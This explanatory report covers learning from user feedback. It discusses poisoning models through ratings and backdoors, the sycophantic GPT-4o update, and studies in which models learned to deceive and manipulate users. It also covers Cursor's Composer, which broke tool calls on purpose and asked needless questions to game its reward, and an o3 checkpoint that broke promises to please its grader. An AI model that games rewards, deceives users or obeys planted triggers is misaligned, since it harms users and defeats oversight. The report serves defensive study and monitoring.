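Suppose an old checkpoint suggested edit A 80% of the time and edit B 20% of the time, and Cursor has 1,000 logged reactions. The current model suggests A only 5% of the time, so 800 of those reactions are to an edit it now rarely suggests. Engineers can correct for this by counting each reaction to A 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625 times and each reaction to B 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times. But then the 200 reactions to B make up 95% of the total weight, and an accidental rejection of B counts nearly five times. Old data can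 also keep pushing a behaviour further after doing so has stopped helping.

Evidence from Meta also suggests that conversation logs lose value as the model changes. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on newer prompts scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth, which measures how much users engage with the product. This is a commercial measure and doesn't show that the answers were better.

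Tab has an even faster update cycle than Composer. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and programmers accept or ignore a suggestion almost at once. Jackson and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the main improvement was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

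### Speed, noise and the user's part in the example

| Method | From reaction to new weights | What the user contributes | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO on ratings | Often months, depending on the provider's release schedule | The prompt and one click | Few people click, and a click covers the whole answer |
| Self-distillation | As above, or after each reply if the provider trains live | The prompt and a reply in the user's own words | About half of real replies fall short as feedback |
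| Live reinforcement learning, Composer | About five hours | The request, the code and the reaction to the edit | People keep or delete code for many reasons |
| Live reinforcement learning, Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | The code and a keystroke | An ignored suggestion may still have been a good one |

The speed of updates depends mostly on how the provider collects data and releases models. A company could run KTO every few hours if enough users rated answers, or save users' keystrokes for a yearly update. A short cycle keeps the data fresh but leaves less time to notice problems such as reward hacking.

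All the methods deal with noise by averaging over many users. Composer needed large batches even with fresh data, and Ethayarajh and colleagues used 32 rated answers for each KTO update. As coding agents take on longer jobs, Jackson and colleagues expect to get feedback from users less often but to learn more each time, because users will be judging finished work.

Self-distillation lets users express the most, since a whole message shapes the update. A provider can also use the method with messages it writes itself, as Cursor did for a later model, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. When the model tried to use a tool that did not exist, Cursor added a reminder of the available tools to the prompt and, for that step only, trained the model towards the probabilities it produced with the reminder. No user's words enter the correction, but the company can correct only the faults it has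 noticed.

All of these methods update the model to make an answer it wrote more or less likely. This only partly limits what users can teach it, because a user can ask the model to repeat a sentence word for word and then click thumbs up.

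## Estimating what a malicious user can teach the model

Someone attacking a shared model from an ordinary account chooses the prompts and ratings, but the model writes the answers. The attacker cannot edit those answers, see the rest of the training data, or decide which conversations the provider keeps. Most studies of data poisoning use a threat model (a description of what the attacker can and cannot do) that assumes a stronger attacker than this one.

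*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) warned that companies that train on users' data let adversaries add to the training data, but its attacker wrote the answers as well as the prompts. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), the attacker reversed selected judgements in a preference dataset to make the model write longer answers whenever a prompt contained a certain word. With that word present, 70% of the answers were longer than an unpoisoned model's, compared with 46% when the researchers reversed judgements at random. Selecting the right judgements requires access to the whole dataset, which no user has.

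In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (2024), Chen, Guo and colleagues studied malicious users who supplied only prompts, which is closer to what an ordinary user can do. When their prompts made up 1% of the training data, the model's answers to prompts with a chosen keyword scored up to twice as high for toxicity.

### Planting a claim with ratings alone

In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can only send prompts and rate responses. The attack works because users can get a model to write many sentences it would never offer unprompted, by asking it to quote, play a role or choose between alternatives. If such a sentence is false and the user gives it a thumbs up, preference tuning makes it more likely, regardless of why the model wrote it. Some of that increase carries over to the model's answers to plain questions on the same subject, because the same weights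 produce them, so the effect isn't limited to complying with odd requests.

The main experiment used Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 with 7 billion weights. The researchers trained it with KTO on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 were poisoned: they contained statements about an animal that does not exist and were rated positively. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers rated by an AI model. The researchers then tested Zephyr with multiple-choice questions about the animal.

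| Training data | How often the model chose the planted answer |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5% |
| 200 poisoned ratings, two versions of the attack | 51% and 65% |
| 200 false answers that the attacker wrote into the data directly | 97% |

Each question offered two answers, so a model that guessed at random would choose the planted one half the time. A result of 51% therefore means the attack removed the model's preference for its original answer without creating a firm preference for the planted one. The attacker who could write the data did far better, and also got the falsehood into 93% of answers to open questions. This stronger attack lowered the model's score on a short version of MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge for language models, only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a provider that checked only such scores would not have noticed it.

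Few users give a chatbot two options to choose from, so the open-ended tests matter more. GPT-4o graded the model's answers, with 70% of the grade for openly repeating the planted claim and 30% for subtler traces. An answer counted as poisoned if it scored at least 0.4, so subtler traces alone were not enough. The attack by ratings was much weaker in these tests. An attacker is unlikely to supply half of a large provider's ratings, but even when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of the answers counted as poisoned.

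Insecure code was easier to plant than a false claim. The researchers rewarded code that skipped a security check when connecting to a website, and the trained model produced such code in 60% of open-ended tests. The difference is plausible because insecure code differs from the safe version by a few characters, whereas a false claim has to replace whatever else the model might have written about the subject. The insecure code is also more worrying because it runs, so a programmer may well be satisfied and give it a good rating.

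Hillel and colleagues also varied the proportion of poisoned examples, mostly using datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples of which 10%, 30% or 40% were poisoned. They report measurable effects from a few hundred poisoned examples. The later version of the paper gives a success rate of 73% with one poisoned example per hundred ordinary ones, but an earlier version gives the same rate for a different proportion, so the figure is a poor basis for an estimate.

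The later version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, adds tests of direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers. The attack succeeded in only 11% of cases in one test and 5% in another. The abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* nevertheless calls the vulnerability "not loss-specific", meaning that it doesn't depend on the training method. That is true in the sense that the attack still sometimes worked with the second method. But the experiments don't establish why the first method was so much easier to attack, which a provider choosing between the two would want to know.

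### From a small experiment to a commercial product

Several features of the set-up favoured the attacker. Zephyr-7B had already trained on UltraFeedback, so it probably had little left to learn from the ordinary ratings and learned mostly from the poisoned ones. The experiment used at most 10,000 ordinary ratings, which a popular chatbot could collect in a day. Nobody filtered the data. Hillel and colleagues told major providers about the attack, and they acknowledge that providers may already have filters that stop it.

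The ordinary ratings also had nothing to do with the subject under attack. In a real product, people who know a subject will ask about it too, and some will click thumbs down on a false answer. An attacker who wants the model to misstate the capital of France has to outweigh those ratings, but one who invents an animal or makes a false claim about a small company may be the only person rating answers on that subject in a given month.

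A provider can also keep users' ratings from changing the model's weights directly. At Meta, ratings only help rank candidate answers. A planted claim would have to appear among those candidates and then score well with a model that the attacker's ratings never trained. Meta chose this arrangement for reasons unrelated to attackers. Besides the biases already described, Nie and colleagues found that the models that predict ratings responded to how pleased a user had seemed earlier in the conversation instead of to the latest answer. An attempt to rely on user signals in version 12 also failed.

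The first version of *LLM Hypnosis* tested only two factual prompts, four news headlines and one coding flaw, all on one model. The later version cross-checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B, another small model. In a separate check that involved no training, GPT-5 also wrote the false answers when prompted in the same way, so stronger models do produce the answers the attack needs.

Other research suggests that teaching a model a claim it will state freely takes far more than 200 examples. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents, each about 500 tokens long, that presented a false claim as true. The models typically began to treat the claim as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims took more. For at least one claim, repeating a smaller set of documents worked less well. With the same amount of computation, 2,000 distinct documents produced a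 belief score of 50%, compared with 80% for 40,000. The researchers wrote every word of the training text, and someone who can only rate answers would be unlikely to need fewer examples, which fits the weak open-ended results in *LLM Hypnosis*.

The experiment also left out a real attacker's ability to query each new version of the model, check whether it has learned the claim, and try again before the next update. An attacker gets many more attempts if the provider retrains every few hours than if it retrains twice a year.

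### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

The risk to a large product depends on whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data. In the main *LLM Hypnosis* experiment, the attacker supplied 200 examples, which made up 10% of the data. The invented chatbot described earlier receives 80,000 honest ratings a month. An attacker would need only 200 poisoned ratings there if the number matters, but about 8,900 if the share does. With eight million honest ratings, reaching the same share would take almost 890,000.

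The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from a different kind of attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining text. The documents planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

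One hundred poisoned documents failed to implant the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate. The results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team trained through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

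Hillel and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to take their attack more seriously, but it applies only partly to false claims. A backdoor's trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding clean text does nothing to counteract it. Honest conversations about a real subject, however, do counteract a false claim about it. The attacker's influence therefore probably depends on their share of the ratings *on that subject*. Suppose 40 of the 80,000 honest conversations concern a small company and 20,000 concern income tax. An attacker who added 200 ratings on either subject would supply 83% of the ratings about the company but only 1% of those about tax. *LLM Hypnosis* could not test this, because none of its ordinary ratings concerned the planted claims.

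Studies of poisoned preference data have usually reported the share of examples that were poisoned. PoisonBench (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks during preference tuning that make a model mention a chosen brand or person, or make it less helpful or honest. Across 21 models, the attacks grew stronger as the poisoned share rose, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. But in a dataset of fixed size, doubling the share also doubles the number of poisoned examples, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Souly and colleagues criticize earlier work in general for often reporting a percentage without testing how attack success changes with the mixture.

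One result does suggest a high threshold for preference data. Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a universal backdoor, a trigger that makes a model comply with any harmful request. The attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned, according to the summary in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). This may be partly because the backdoor had to change the response to every kind of harmful request, and partly because the poisoned data affected the language model only through a reward model.

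The share clearly matters for damage to the model as a whole. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a set share of the pretraining text and compared each model with a clean twin. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results, which drifted with the model's size and the length of training. Under standard smoothness assumptions a would be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. To explain them, the researchers solved a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. With a tail parameter q, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the data grow only in step with the number of quantities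 to be learned, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. For q = 4 these come to about 0.67 and 1.5. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would then reduce the damage about 5-fold in one case and 32-fold in the other. Dilution helps in both, but an attacker who wants to make a large product worse for everyone needs a great deal of data.

### Clean data that make an attack stronger

Adding clean examples can even help the attacker. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported an experiment in which they told Qwen3-8B to reply only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of them, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for users with other names to the training data, the model answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and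 on none of the others.

In the poisoned examples, the task and the name always occur together, so nothing in the data ties the hidden trait to the name in particular. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the trait, and training on both links the trait to the name. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for the fraction of the trait that the model shows when the trigger appears:

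L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. (This q has nothing to do with the tail parameter above.) The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives these results:

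| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity q | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 25% |
| 50 | 100,000 | 1 | 3% |

The experiments broadly agree. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data reduced the German answers to zero, and with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn anything. Once a training batch contains fewer than one poisoned example on average, adding more clean data weakens the attack again.

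Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models on complete examples, not on ratings, and most of their experiments used the same name as the trigger. Still, a provider's logs are full of honest conversations that differ from an attacker's only in lacking the trigger. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that clean data can weaken a different poisoning attack if the defender has enough trusted data. A provider therefore can't assume that a bigger pool of data makes a narrow attack harmless. The added data does nothing against some attacks and may help a few by supplying the missing contrast between conversations with and without the trigger.

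### Whether later training removes the poison

Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining backdoors in models that had not gone through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and preference tuning that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller test, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed into the training data.

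In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The largest model had 4 billion weights. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, it ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The attack succeeded more often on larger models.

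The attack nearly disappeared when fewer documents were poisoned. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents to produce gibberish, a simpler behaviour that had to survive less training. Because the amount of pretraining text stayed the same, the experiment cannot show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text. Users can carry out this attack only by publishing text that a crawler later collects.

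Clean preference tuning sometimes removes a backdoor, but not always. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), it deactivated a backdoor planted in an earlier fine-tuning stage. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate with the file path fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. The results likely differ because the preference data in the first case dealt with harmful requests, which the backdoor had taught the model to accept, whereas safety preferences have little bearing on which command an agent types. Poisoned ratings enter during preference tuning, which is often one of the last stages, so there may be little clean training left to undo their effect before release.

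For planning, a provider could assume that a few hundred poisoned ratings might change the model's behaviour on inputs honest users never send, such as a rare phrase or a question about an invented subject. Getting the model to state a false claim freely probably takes thousands. Making the model worse for everyone takes a noticeable share of all the data. These are rough guesses from small models, and none of these studies held the number of poisoned ratings constant while adding millions of honest ones. One determined person could leave a few hundred ratings by hand, but whether they could leave thousands depends on how many accounts they can run.

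### Tay, and the lack of a confirmed case

The best-known story about users corrupting a chatbot is that of Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and shut down 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites Tay as an example of people purposefully poisoning training data, but no one outside Microsoft knows whether that happened. Many of the offensive posts resulted from users telling Tay to repeat after them, which a program can do without learning anything. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but the public never found out whether the repeating was a built-in feature or something Tay had learned.

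Tay did more than repeat what users told it to say. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied that the Holocaust was made up, an answer nobody had dictated. The reply could have come from its original training data, from messages it had recently read or from something it learned that day. The last explanation is possible because Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversations, but there is no public evidence that users' messages changed its weights in the 16 hours it was online. Tay also posted in public, so everyone could see an insult it echoed, whereas a chatbot today usually shows its reply only to the person who asked.

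Neither *LLM Hypnosis* nor the other poisoning studies discussed here report a commercial model being corrupted through ratings. Real logs do contain feedback that could reinforce bad behavior, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a user praises a model for answers it gave after a jailbreak. The user may have been pleased rather than trying to influence training, and nothing indicates that any product learned from the exchange. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because providers publish little about what they find in their data, and a planted falsehood about an obscure subject would look like any other mistake.

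## Checking for harmful behaviour learned from ordinary users

A model can also learn harmful behaviour when nobody is attacking it. Ordinary users' ratings probably contributed to the harmful behaviour of a GPT‑4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of the truth or their own interests. OpenAI says it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

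OpenAI builds such an update from many small changes, which it tests separately, combines and tests again. This one included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

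In an early assessment, OpenAI thought each of the changes might have contributed. It had also seen saved memories make sycophancy worse in some cases. The ratings are the most likely cause, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe any experiment that removed only them.

An invented example shows how changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share w of the total reward, the two answers earn

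honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once w, the weight given to approval, is more than a third. A single change that gives approval a fifth of the weight leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size raises w to 0.4, which puts the flattering answer ahead, by 0.72 to 0.68.

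OpenAI's tests before the release mostly gave good results. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs up and thumbs down, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs up, so the test was unlikely to reveal that users were approving of harmful behaviour.

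The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the company was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance.

Expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, came closest to catching the problem. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

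By Sunday, two days of watching how people used the update had convinced OpenAI to begin reversing it. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

In its fuller account of May 2, OpenAI promised to change the review itself. It would add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight. It would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It would give some versions to volunteers first. It would also announce small updates and explain their known limitations, which it had not done this time because it expected the change to be subtle.

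The company promised to let testers' judgement block a release, which addresses the decision that went wrong in April. A trial with volunteers would help less if the company mainly asked them whether they liked the model.

### How users rate conversations that may harm them

OpenAI did not publish the ratings behind its assessment, but researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions have studied ratings of Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the model's, or let the model make personal decisions for them. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and classified the conversations.

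The first sample contained 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A typical user in these conversations asked Claude to judge a partner or draft a message to send, and accepted what it wrote.

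A second sample contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions. When there were signs that the harm had happened, users who had, for example, sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it gave fewer thumbs up than average. But users who had adopted a false belief still gave more than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

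This limits what OpenAI's promise about long-term satisfaction could achieve. Asking people a month later would pick up the regretted message, but it could miss the harm to someone whom the chatbot has convinced that his neighbours are spying on him, because he may still be grateful for its help.

The ratings show less about cause. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People in distress might give a thumbs up to any patient reply. The classifications are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, on a scale with only four levels. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed.

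A provider that doesn't train directly on ratings may avoid some of this problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering picks changed little as the groups grew. This suggests that the preference model didn't share the bias towards disempowering answers that users' ratings suggest, but didn't select against such answers either.

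### What training on such ratings can produce

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models almost entirely on ratings to find out how far a model might go to win good ones. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, and a second model rated its answers as those users would. The best and worst conversations became the thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples for a round of training with KTO, which learns from single ratings. The updated model then talked to more simulated users, and the cycle repeated.

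The researchers chose four situations in which a bad answer might please the user.

| Situation | Why a bad answer can earn a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | The user wants support for something harmful, such as going back to a drug | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket or a table | The user cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
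| Advice on a risky choice | The user is undecided, and is happy for the rest of the chat after making the harmful choice | Leave out the risks, for example of skipping medicine after a transplant |
| Political questions | The user wants agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

At the start, the model behaved well in almost every case except some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The behaviour first arose by chance, because the model's answers vary a little each time. The more indulgent answers scored better, so each round of training made them more likely.

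In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with only 2% of users doing so. Saved notes described these users as gullible and the others as independent. The model learned to give harmful answers to the 2% while treating everyone else properly.

In one comparison, two users with the same name each sent the same message about shouting at a colleague and snapping at his wife. The model gave the "independent" user sympathy and help with his anger, but told the "gullible" one that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

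This works like a backdoor planted by an attacker, except that it arises without anyone planting it and is triggered by a type of user. Ratings from paid annotators carry less of this risk because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. The saved notes made the two groups of users easy to tell apart, but when half of the users were gullible, models also learned to target the gullible ones from subtler cues, such as small differences in their first messages.

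Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from public safety datasets into every round, but this made little difference even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. Different versions of this filter used a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and one version also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting.

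The filter failed in two ways. In the personal and political conversations, it removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder for both a filter and the user to spot than a lie. For example, when the booking tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the model agreed that reading subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

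Standard tests detected little of this harmful behaviour. The table shows scores on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, with higher scores being worse.

| Model | Sycophancy when answering questions | Sycophancy when giving feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Personal problems, all users reward harm | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Personal problems, 2% of users reward harm | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
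| Personal problems, with safety examples mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The model that lied about bookings scored the same on these tests as it had before its training. The model trained with safety examples looked safer than the original, although it still encouraged users to harm themselves or others. A provider that relied on the tests would have been more confident in releasing it than in releasing the original.

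The researchers used simulated users because deploying such models to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, and they wrote the prompts that determined what those users would reward. The Claude ratings make it more believable that some real people reward harmful answers, but they don't show that 2% do. Commercial providers also combine ratings with other signals, which should restrain a model more than in this experiment. The GPT‑4o update suggests that these signals can fail to restrain a model, though the results were milder than in the experiment.

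### Reward hacking at Cursor

The behaviour in these experiments is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Cursor found two cases in Composer, the coding model it retrains on programmers' reactions.

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to open a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor at first discarded any training example containing an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this let it avoid a penalty.

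Some simple arithmetic shows why this paid. Suppose success earns 1 and failure costs 1. A model that succeeds with probability p earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

by trying. A discarded example has no effect on the weights, which amounts to a reward of 0. Breaking the call is therefore better than trying whenever p is below one half. Cursor repaired the fault by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In this arithmetic they would then earn −1, and trying would never be worse.

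In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so code it never wrote could not count against it. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions can be welcome when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function discouraged asking too many. Without intervention, the model would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the share of edits stabilised.

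Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a programmer who needs working code is harder to satisfy. The company can then use each attempted hack to find and fix problems in its training.

This is partly right, because programmers can run the code and soon find out whether it works. But Cursor caught the second hack through its own monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues do not explain how it noticed the first. They also argue that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but users sometimes approve of bad responses. ChatGPT's users liked the sycophantic GPT‑4o in the A/B test, and the person whose restaurant booking was made up won't find out until the evening of the dinner. Users expose cheating best when they can soon see the result and judge it.

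### Models that side with their grader

Composer exploited particular gaps in its reward. A model could also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader will reward and doing that, even against the wishes of its users or developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and presents a way to measure it. The grader in the study is an automated program that scores answers, not a user, but the result still matters to a provider that trains on user ratings. A model with this habit may behave well in release tests only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour.

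A reward-seeking model and an honest one act alike as long as the grader rewards honesty. To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. Setting the grader against the leadership was necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that everyone else likes it too. The measure is

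gap = rate of cheating when the grader wants the task finished − rate of cheating when the grader wants honesty.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late checkpoint from one training run of OpenAI's o3.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
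|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it saw any of the documents. It became honest when it learned from them that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said the leadership wanted the task finished.

The researchers found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices between those other three changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests through another group's training. On one style choice, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for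 the original model.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that a company could treat a sudden rise in the gap during training as a sign that its grader is rewarding something the developers did not intend. They have not yet shown that this works. The trend comes from a single run without safety training, so it doesn't describe the o3 that the public used, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. The method also took a lot of adjustment to get right, so a provider that found no gap in a new model could not be sure whether the model was sound or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

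### Warning signs

A measure used in the reward is a poor way to detect harmful behaviour, since training raises it whether or not the model improves. The signs of harmful behaviour below come from other sources, such as tool logs, expert judgement and what users write later.

| What to compare | Warning sign | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings and experts' opinions of the same version | Ratings rise while testers feel uneasy, even if they can't say why | GPT‑4o |
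| Answers to the same message with different saved notes about the user | The advice changes in substance when the notes suggest a gullible or fragile person | Williams and colleagues |
| What the model tells users and what its tools report | It claims success after an error, or more users give up on a task after one | Williams and colleagues |
| Shares of broken tool calls, questions and edits in successive checkpoints | One of them moves sharply, especially on hard tasks | Cursor |
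| A rating and what the same user writes afterwards | A thumbs up followed by regret, or by increasingly elaborate false beliefs | Sharma and colleagues |
| Behaviour under opposite beliefs about the grader | The gap grows from one checkpoint to the next | Højmark and colleagues |

Comparing answers with tool logs is probably the easiest of these checks, because a program can do much of it and nobody has to judge whether an answer was good for the user. Cursor's counts are nearly as simple, but they need to be split by task difficulty, since a model that breaks its tool calls only on the hardest tenth of tasks may barely change the overall average.

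Checking the conversations themselves takes more than a few spot checks. If 1 conversation in 1,300 has severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, a reviewer would have to read about 3,900 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing a single case. Reading 200 would give a chance of about 14%. A reviewer who instead read 200 conversations about relationships and lifestyle could expect to find around 16 with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Reading each conversation in full helps because false beliefs tend to grow over many exchanges, and Anthropic says its own safeguards mostly work on one exchange at a time.

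## Setting rate limits and account checks

Anyone who wants to poison a model with ratings needs an account, and perhaps many. Providers set rate limits, which cap the number of requests, messages or tokens each account can use in a given period. Limiting how many of one person's ratings go into training would protect better against poisoning than limiting messages, but only if the provider can tell when one person controls several accounts.

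### How a rate limit works

Anthropic's API uses a method called a token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The tokens in this name are permits to send a request, not pieces of text. Suppose the bucket holds at most 10 permits and gains one every second, or 60 a minute. A program that has been idle sends eight requests at once and has two permits left. Three seconds later it has five, so if it sends six more requests, five go through and the server rejects the sixth. In any t seconds the program can send at most

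10 + t

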